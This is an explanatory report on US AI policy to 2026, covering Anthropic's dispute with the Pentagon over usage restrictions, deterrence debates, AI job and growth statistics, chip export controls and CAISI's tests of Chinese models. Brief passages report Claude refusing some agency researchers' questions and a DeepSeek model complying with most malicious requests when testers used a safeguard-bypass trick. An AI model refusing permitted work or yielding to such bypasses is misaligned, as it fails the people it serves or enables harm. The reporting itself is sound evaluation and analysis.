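The military began to use Claude in various operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The "any lawful use" rule of January 2026 then caused a conflict because Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

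In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive argued that the law is a weak safeguard against surveillance because the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life (Amodei, 2026). His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly technical. He accepted that they might prove vital to national defence but thought current models were too unreliable to control them. He said that Anthropic had offered to help improve their reliability and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

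Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. If so, the two sides disagreed less about these uses than about who should have the power to rule them out. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not restrict lawful operations, and a commander has good reason to worry about software that might not carry out an order in combat. Anthropic held that a company may decide what it sells and on what terms.

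Amodei also complained that the Pentagon had contradicted itself by threatening both to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to remove the restrictions. The threats are easier to reconcile than he suggested, since a military that depends on a product has the most to fear from a supplier that might withhold it. But the measures do conflict, because the label would remove Claude from military systems and the Act would keep it there.

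Hegseth carried out the first threat. Between February 27 and March 3, he and President Trump designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and calls the government's record supporting them "slim". In August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company, finding that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

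Hegseth had made a second designation under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld it two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the two courts could reach opposite results on the same facts because the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers risks from "any person". The appeals judges did not find that Anthropic had meant any harm.

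The judges in the majority relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer some questions from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought that the law also required malicious intent. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after delivery, and that the company had later resolved the refusals. The ruling therefore gives little reason to believe that Claude was sabotaged or unsafe. It mainly shows how much freedom judges give the military to choose its suppliers.

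Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. On November 20, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. He complained that it barred the military from using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development, a much wider restriction than the two Amodei described.

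### Decisive advantage or slow absorption

The Pentagon's hurry makes the most sense if a small lead in AI could decide a war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defend a strong form of this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Schmidt had chaired the commission that urged Congress to spend far more on AI. The three expect that AI systems will eventually do AI research themselves, so a lead of a few months could grow into one no rival can close. The leader might then develop weapons that break the nuclear balance, for instance by locating an enemy's submarines or disabling its missiles.

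"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state that expected a rival to overtake it in AI would sabotage the leading project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if these failed, with strikes on data centres. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and recommends that governments make it more stable.

Critics doubt the nuclear comparison. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, while the new scheme relies on a preventive attack against a project whose progress outsiders have to guess. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the scheme's stability in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), a commentary for RAND. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that a state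 could miss a breakthrough or mistake ordinary progress for a dash to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that large AI projects are hard to hide and that Cold War deterrence worked without exact red lines. They are probably right that large projects are hard to hide, but satellite photographs of a data centre don't show what the model inside it can do, and a government would need to know that before it risked a war.

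The political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that a lead in invention lasts. Like the CNAS study that compared AI to electricity, he puts more weight on wide use. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies three industrial revolutions and finds that the most successful countries were those that spread new general-purpose technologies most widely through their economies. They succeeded, even when another country did better research, because they had many ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology. *Engines of Power* (2023), which he wrote with Allan Dafoe, applies the argument to war, with electricity as its main example. Armies took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they first had to develop new equipment, skills and ways of working.

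The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up its own adoption. Electricity couldn't rewrite an army's software or plan its supply routes, but an advanced AI system might. Adoption would still take time, because factories would have to build weapons, soldiers would have to train with them and commanders would have to trust them. The American record supports Ding on weapons, since Replicator missed its target even though the technology existed. It is less clear for office work. Before GenAI.mil, perhaps 80,000 people in the department used AI, and by September 2026 up to 2 million used the platform each week, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI official, in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. This record is not enough to show what would happen with a system far more capable than any in use, the case that worries Hendrycks and his co-authors.

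In *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a RAND paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd try to prepare for either outcome. They list five problems: a sudden "wonder weapon", a broader shift in the balance of power, amateurs who gain the ability to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act as independent agents, and instability caused by the race to develop AGI. In a RAND interview, *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Mitre warned against solving one problem at the expense of the others. For example, a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project might secure an American lead but push China into a race, while a moratorium might prevent a rogue AI but let China move ahead.

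Congress adopted part of this advice by requiring the Pentagon to plan for AGI. Section 1535 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defence officials. According to Lawfare, the committee must forecast AI development, assess what adversaries are doing and write policies to limit the risks. The act does not define AGI, so the committee has to choose its own definition.

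The secretary had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, and it must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. By late November 2026 it did not appear to have published anything, perhaps only because its report was not yet due. But Hegseth had by then spent most of a year speeding up adoption without public advice from the committee meant to look ahead.

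### Indicators and dates

Officials judge military AI mainly by the systems they have fielded, the speed of decisions and the contracts they have signed. Hegseth added measures of how quickly projects deploy AI and how often staff use it, and he wants future funding to depend mainly on usage and "mission impact". Usage is easy to count but is a poor measure of fighting power, since a clerk who drafts emails with GenAI.mil counts as much as an officer who uses it to plan a strike. Decision speed is closer to what matters in war, but decisions also get faster when people check them less.

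Procurement figures show what officials want and whom they trust, but not how well the technology works in combat. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to use their technology in classified work such as planning operations and selecting targets. Okaz's *البنتاغون يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية* notes that Anthropic was not among them. Having several suppliers makes the Pentagon less vulnerable to any one company's refusal.

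Congress has asked for better evidence about the Pentagon's AI models. A provision of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, described by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, requires a standard method for assessing them. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, the Pentagon must assess its major systems by 2028, more than a decade after Maven began.

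| Military effect | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named | By April 2017 | Work's memo links AI to advantage over adversaries |
| Measured | By August 2024 | The 18th Airborne Corps compares the staff needed for targeting |
| Acted on | August 2018 | Congress requires the Pentagon to coordinate its work on AI |

Work's memo cites "numerous studies", so other officials or advisers had probably identified the effect before him. The date for measurement relies on a loose standard, because the corps measured one task in exercises, not the effect of AI on a war. The binding measure is section 238 of the defence act for fiscal 2019, which Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed to revise in 2026. Directive 3000.09 had bound the Pentagon since 2012, but its purpose was to prevent accidents with autonomous weapons, whether or not they used AI.

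## Jobs and growth in official forecasts and statistics, 2016 to 2026

In 2016, White House economists expected AI to put low-paid workers' jobs at the most risk. Ten years later, the clearest sign of trouble is among young people in office jobs such as software development and customer service. Congress's forecasters expect AI to add only a little to growth.

### The low-wage forecast of 2016

In *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, released on December 20, 2016, White House economists said they expected AI to raise productivity, change which skills employers wanted, and destroy some jobs while creating others. They declined to predict the size or timing of these effects but thought that drivers and cashiers, at a minimum, would probably lose their jobs or see them change.

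The White House economists based their estimate for low-paid work on a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who had asked AI experts which occupations foreseeable technology could replace within a decade or two. The economists sorted those occupations by pay and reported that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, against 31 percent of jobs paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more. These figures are less reliable than they look, because the economists treated them as shares of jobs in the text but labelled the axis of their chart "median probability of automation", which is a different quantity.

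Frey and Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation, while researchers at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated 9 percent. The estimates differ mostly because Frey and Osborne judged whole occupations, while the OECD researchers looked at separate tasks and found that most jobs include some that a machine can't do. The White House economists also looked at tasks when they studied self-driving vehicles. They estimated that the technology threatened 80 to 100 percent of heavy-truck driving jobs but only 30 to 40 percent of school-bus driving jobs, because school-bus drivers also look after children.

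Their main mistake was about office work. They wrote that AI could not replicate creativity, social intelligence or human judgement, so they expected highly educated workers to be fairly safe in the near term. They noted that machines were getting better at translation and basic writing, but only in a text box about more radical possibilities. An official who planned around the main forecast would have prepared to retrain truck drivers. The next administration's economists also used self-driving vehicles as their case study. The Council of Economic Advisers (2019) predicted that AI might replace human labour in many tasks for some years but would ultimately raise real wages.

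### How economists estimate exposure

By 2024, generative AI could write a passable report, and economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) ranked jobs very differently. *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies were highly exposed to AI, compared with 40 percent in emerging economies and 26 percent in poor countries. The share was highest in rich countries because more people there work in offices. Within countries, exposure rose with education.

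To build such an estimate, economists list the abilities each occupation requires and score how much they overlap with what AI applications can do. This score is the occupation's exposure. The IMF team added a second score, complementarity, which measures how much an occupation's setting protects workers from replacement. Judges and clerks both work with text and are highly exposed. But society is unlikely to let software decide court cases without supervision, so AI will probably help judges and may replace clerks. The team called a score "high" if it was above the median, then counted the workers in each type of occupation. In the average advanced economy, 27 percent of workers had high-exposure jobs with high complementarity, and 33 percent had high-exposure jobs with low complementarity.

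The method behind that 33 percent can't produce a forecast of job losses. The scores are relative, so they show only that, for example, clerks are more exposed than dishwashers. If AI suddenly became twice as useful in every occupation, the ranking would stay the same. Cazzaniga and colleagues also held the size of each industry and the tasks in each job fixed, and they left out what AI costs and how fast firms adopt it.

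They also left out customers' response, which can turn a job loss into a gain. Suppose that AI lets each of a firm's ten translators do 25 percent more work, and the firm lowers its prices. The firm then needs about nine translators if customers order 10 percent more translation, and about eleven if they order 40 percent more. The translators' exposure score is the same in both cases.

The IMF team's findings only partly reversed the 2016 forecast. Jobs with high exposure and low complementarity were spread fairly evenly across income levels, while jobs that AI was likely to assist were concentrated among the well paid. Higher earners now shared the risk, but they also had more to gain. The White House Council of Economic Advisers made a similar distinction in *Potential Labor Market Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which reserved the label "potentially AI-vulnerable" for workers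 in highly exposed jobs that demanded only modest performance in the activities AI could do.

### Counting the firms that use AI

Since September 2023, the US Census Bureau has measured actual AI use by asking firms about it in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which it runs every two weeks. At first it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", and 3.7 percent said yes. The share reached 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 and 10 percent in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation.

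That wording missed many users. A bakery that used a chatbot to write advertisements and sort its tax records could truthfully answer no, since it didn't use AI to bake the bread. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the bureau began asking about AI "in any business function" instead in November 2025. The share jumped to 17.3 percent.

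Very little of the jump was growth in AI use. If ten of 100 firms use AI to make what they sell and another eight use it only for marketing or bookkeeping, switching from the old question to the new one raises the count of AI users from ten to eighteen, although no firm has changed anything. In the real survey, some firms probably did start using AI between September and November. But the share had been rising by about a quarter of a percentage point a month under the old wording, which would explain roughly half a point of a jump of more than seven.

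The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months under the new wording. This increase does not come from the change in wording, but comparing 3.7 percent under the old wording with 22 percent under the new would make AI use appear to have grown sixfold in under three years. Multiplying the growth within each series gives a little over threefold, which is still approximate because it assumes that AI use in production and in office tasks grew at similar rates.

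The survey also asks firms about their plans to use AI, and these have been fairly accurate. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9 percent of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use matched the plans by the end of June. Firms' plans were about as accurate a year later. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper based on answers from November 2025 to January 2026, reports that firms expected use to reach 22 percent within six months.

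The same paper shows that measured AI use depends on whether one counts firms or workers. 18 percent of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers, because large companies are more likely to use it. Neither figure measures how much work AI does, since a firm counts as a user whether it asks a chatbot for one slogan or has rebuilt its whole customer service around AI.

### Young workers

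Payroll records come closer to measuring an effect on jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which handles payroll for American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracked employment in each from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

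Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations had 89 young workers for every 100 in 2022, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had kept pace with the others. The 19 percent is therefore a gap between the two sets of occupations and does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by about 6 percent.

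Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Those who already had such jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work, a pattern that is hard to explain without AI.

Other explanations for the fall in hiring are plausible. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Remote work may also have contributed, because many jobs that AI can do can also be done from home, and firms may hire fewer beginners when nobody is in the office to train them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI after adjusting for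 each factor.

| Adjustment | Employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 percentage points |
| Interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Interest rates explain almost none of the difference, and remote work explains a small part. Education explains about half, but that is hard to interpret. If graduates had a few bad years for some unrelated reason, adjusting for education rightly removes that effect. But if AI hurts graduates in particular by doing the kind of work they learned at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. With all three adjustments, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 19 points to a rise of about 3, so the data no longer rule out zero.

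There are other reasons for caution. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than average, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. However, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the United States and Britain.

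A separate analysis by Wu found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates. This is compatible with the payroll data, because the unemployment rate counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a shop manager isn't counted as unemployed. Growth in jobs less exposed to AI also made up for most of the losses, so total employment in the 22–25 age group fell by only about 2 percent.

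The definition of the study's headline number changed, as the Census survey's did. Earlier versions of the study reported declines of 13 and then 16 percent, which were statistical estimates that adjusted for events at each firm. The 19 percent figure is an unadjusted comparison. By that same measure the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by four points in a year, not the six points between 13 and 19.

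### What official forecasters assume about growth

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that makes forecasts for Congress, has to estimate AI's effect on growth because growth determines tax revenue. In December 2024 it published a paper that discussed AI's possible effects on the economy and the budget but gave no single estimate. CBO (2026) listed generative AI among the factors that would support growth in 2027 and 2028. According to AEI, a conservative research institute in Washington, CBO assumed that AI would raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year from 2026 to 2036. Over ten years, that would make the economy about 1 percent larger.

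In 2016, White House economists cited an estimate that industrial robots raised productivity growth by 0.36 points a year in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. CBO expects generative AI to have less than a third of that effect. That may be too cautious, but slower growth in the labour force, partly because of reduced immigration, would outweigh even a much larger gain from AI. AEI reports that CBO expects the economy to grow by 1.8 percent a year through 2036, while the Trump administration expects 3 percent. If the administration is right, the economy will be about 12 percent larger after ten years than CBO expects.

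Some of the optimism is about construction. Lawder and Cowan reported that administration officials predicted growth of 3 to 4 percent for 2026 as investment in factories and AI data centres rose. A new data centre adds to output while workers are building and equipping it, even if the models it runs never make anyone more productive. CBO's estimate of 0.1 percentage points covers the benefits of using AI, which may take much longer to appear.

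The distinction also matters to central banks. Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump nominated to lead the Federal Reserve, argued that AI would let the economy produce more without inflation and that interest rates could therefore be lower. But firms that borrow heavily to build data centres push rates up in the meantime. The Federal Reserve's quarterly projections cover growth, unemployment and inflation but give no separate figure for AI, so they don't settle the question.

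In November 2025, even as AI was improving, Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the forecasts for the Treasury's budgets, cut its assumption for medium-term productivity growth from 1.3 to 1 percent a year. British productivity had disappointed forecasters for well over a decade, and any gain they expected from AI was too small to prevent the cut.

### Slow diffusion or fast automation

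The best-known argument for modest forecasts is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change the economy gradually, as electricity did, a comparison Ding also makes for armies. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and changing how people work. Laboratory progress can be very fast while working practices change slowly.

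One reason is that tests exaggerate how useful a model is. A model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers spend little of their day on anything like exam questions. Another reason is risk. A hospital can't let software choose treatments until trials with real patients have shown how it fails, and a cleverer model does not necessarily shorten those trials. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt figures on the number of users, because many people who have tried AI use it for only a small part of their working week. They expect people to keep control of important decisions, so more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI.

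Those who expect fast automation think the comparison with electricity no longer holds once AI can do a whole job. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that joins a firm like a new employee, with an email account and access to shared files. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants around electric motors, but a firm could hire such a worker without reorganising. He adds that companies may not bother to adapt to today's clumsier tools before better ones arrive, in which case the economic effect would come quite suddenly. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put figures on this view in May 2025, when he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years.

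So far the statistics fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account better. Most American firms still report no use of AI, employment has held up, and even the gap among young workers has opened gradually. But Amodei's prediction runs to 2030, and if Aschenbrenner is right, slow adoption now is weak evidence against fast automation later. The young-worker gap gives Aschenbrenner's view some support, because beginners do the self-contained tasks that an AI system could take over first. A rise in dismissals would be stronger support, because a firm that adapts slowly can shrink by hiring fewer people, while one that replaces its staff with drop-in AI workers has to let people go. The payroll data showed no such rise up to June 2026.

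### Three dates for the economic effect

| Economic effect in the United States | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named | February 2016 | The president's annual economic report estimates which jobs automation threatens |
| Measured | September 2023 | The Census Bureau begins to track firms' use of AI |
| Acted on | Apparently not by late 2026 | No binding federal measure aimed at AI's effect on jobs |

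The economic report of February 2016 already included the estimate of 83 percent for low-paid jobs, so the December report was not the first to describe the effect. Fox 5 DC covered the February report in *Automation, robots pose threat to low-wage paying jobs*. The date given for measurement is too early for measurement of AI's consequences, because the Census Bureau measured only its use. A Census survey in 2018 had also asked firms about AI, but it could not show changes from month to month.

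Since March 2025, New York has asked employers on its form for reporting mass layoffs whether automation was a reason. This is the closest thing to a binding measure, but it only gives officials information and doesn't help the people who lose their jobs.

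## Chip export controls and the surprise of DeepSeek, 2022 to 2026

Statistics on jobs and growth show AI's effects only after they occur. American officials who wanted to predict how powerful a rival's AI would become needed an earlier measure, and by 2022 they had settled on computing power.

AI's capabilities had long risen with compute, which depends on chips. Customs officers can stop chips at a border, whereas algorithms and research papers travel freely. A few companies controlled the supply of the best chips. Nvidia, an American firm, designed most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactured them, and the Dutch company ASML built the only machines that could print their finest circuits. Officials could therefore restrict compute as well as measure it.

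Analysts can estimate the compute used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed achieved in practice, and the running time. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each capable of 312 trillion operations a second, would perform about 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40 percent of full speed.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

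In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence urged the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. Eighteen months later the White House decided that this was not enough. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) described the old policy as a "sliding scale" that kept the United States a couple of generations ahead, and said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

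He gave two main reasons. First, he expected computing, along with biotechnology and clean energy, to speed up progress in every other field. Second, he said the sanctions on Russia earlier that year had forced its army to use chips from dishwashers, so export controls could wear down an adversary's forces as well as keep technology away from them.

Three weeks later, on October 7, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the new rules. The bureau wrote in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. It cited China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and an intelligence assessment that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade, but it did not estimate how good Chinese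 AI was.

Earlier controls had mostly applied when a seller knew a product was going to a weapons programme. The Bureau argued that sellers often couldn't know this because China deliberately mixed civilian and military research. It therefore required a licence to send the chips to anyone in China and told exporters to expect a refusal in most cases. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and the help Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories.

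The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed these controls without first publishing a proposal for comment. When companies complained, it replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

### Which chips the rules caught

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number it works on. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, and the multiplication cancels this out. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992 in both cases.

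The second condition was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers split a large model across thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and slow links leave the processors idle.

The A100 met both conditions, the second one exactly. Nvidia responded by making versions of its chips for China with slower links. The H800, which it began selling in 2023, calculated as fast as Nvidia's best chip, the H100, but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It was still legal to export, although its processing speed was more than three times the limit.

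| Chip | Speed on 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | Speed × bit length | Link speed (GB per second) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

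Engineers could work around the Bureau of Industry and Security's link-speed condition, because software can reduce how often chips need to communicate but can't make a slow processor fast. The Bureau dropped the condition in October 2023. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that a chip would now need a licence if it exceeded either the old processing limit or a new limit on "performance density".

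Density is a chip's processing score divided by its area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a company could sell several small chips, each scoring below 4,800, for a buyer to wire together. Three chips that each score 1,800, for example, would together outperform an A100. The new rule set a density limit of 5.92 for any chip scoring at least 1,600. At 300 square millimetres each, those three chips have a density of 6, so the rule covers them.

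Nvidia then designed the H20. Its score of 2,368 is just under 2,400, one of the thresholds at which the Bureau required advance notice of a sale, and its large area keeps its density to about 2.9. The H20 is poor for training, but its ample fast memory makes it good for running trained models. That use became more important once developers found that models answer better when they spend more computation on each question.

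The Bureau also extended the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. It did not stop those companies from renting time on chips in someone else's data centre; it only asked for comments on the problem.

### Compute thresholds for models

Later that month President Biden used compute to decide which American models the government should monitor. His executive order on AI required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25. Developers of models above it must assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, unless they persuade the European Commission that their model poses no such risk. The company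 with 10,000 A100s would take about three months to reach the European threshold and about two and a half years to reach the American one.

A compute threshold is attractive because it can apply before there is a model to test. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before they start it. The threshold also spares small firms, which can't afford such large runs.

A training-compute threshold measures how much computation went into training a model rather than what the model can do. It doesn't account for better algorithms, which let a later model do the same with less compute. It also doesn't fully capture distillation, in which developers train a model on a stronger model's answers, because the count excludes the compute used to train the stronger model. It also leaves out the compute a released model uses to work through a hard problem at length.

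Thresholds based on training computation can miss important models, as DeepSeek's V3 shows. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training as six times the number of active parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek's models alarmed Washington more than any other company's, but even an American company would not have had to report V3 under Biden's order.

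### The DeepSeek shock

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released V3 on December 26, 2024. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, and anyone could download it. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

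Much of the shock came from a $5.6 million figure for training DeepSeek's V3 model. The figure assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for the 2.788 million hours of H800 time that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek stated plainly in its technical report that this covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had spent more than $500 million on chips over its lifetime.

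It is fairer to compare the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3 with the cost of another training run than with the entire budgets of American laboratories, which commentators often used. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was therefore several times cheaper, not a hundred times, when training costs were falling quickly for everyone. Amodei had a commercial interest in making a competitor look ordinary, but DeepSeek had itself reported that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

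The episode fits Kingdon's account of indicators and focusing events well. V3's cost and test scores had been public for a month before most politicians showed any interest. The fall in share prices added no new information about Chinese AI, but it made them pay attention to the subject.

Officials and their advisers drew opposite conclusions about the chip controls. Some thought the controls had failed, because a Chinese firm had nearly matched the leading American models with second-best chips. Scarcity may even have pushed its engineers to use those chips more efficiently. For example, they reserved part of each H800 for managing communication between chips, which made up for some of the speed that Nvidia had removed from the links. If that was typical, the controls were costing American companies sales and helping their competitors become more efficient.

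Others thought the controls had not yet had time to work. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the October 2023 revision. Chips last for years, so a firm that bought them in 2023 could still train competitive models in 2025. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

The second reading fits the dates better. R1 is good evidence that the 2022 rule had a loophole, but it is little evidence about the 2023 rule. If the second reading is right, Chinese models should have fallen further behind as the old chips aged and American firms bought newer ones. Testing this required measuring the gap between Chinese and American models.

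### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave that job to CAISI, the federal testing body. In September CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the programming and hacking tasks than DeepSeek's best, V3.1. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said "American AI dominates".

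The size of the gap depended greatly on the test. In scores CAISI published in December, V3.1 got 89.0 percent on a broad test of knowledge, and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 89.8. On a set of hacking exercises, V3.1 got 40.0 percent and GPT-5 got 73.5. Kimi K2 Thinking, a newer model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was only slightly better than V3.1 overall and got the same score on the hacking exercises.

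For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) turned the scores into a single measure of ability. Its statisticians borrowed a method from school examinations, which estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI rescaled the abilities so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

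CAISI measured how many months DeepSeek's V4 trailed American models by finding when they had reached the same level. It found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were only two months older.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
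| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Hacking exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
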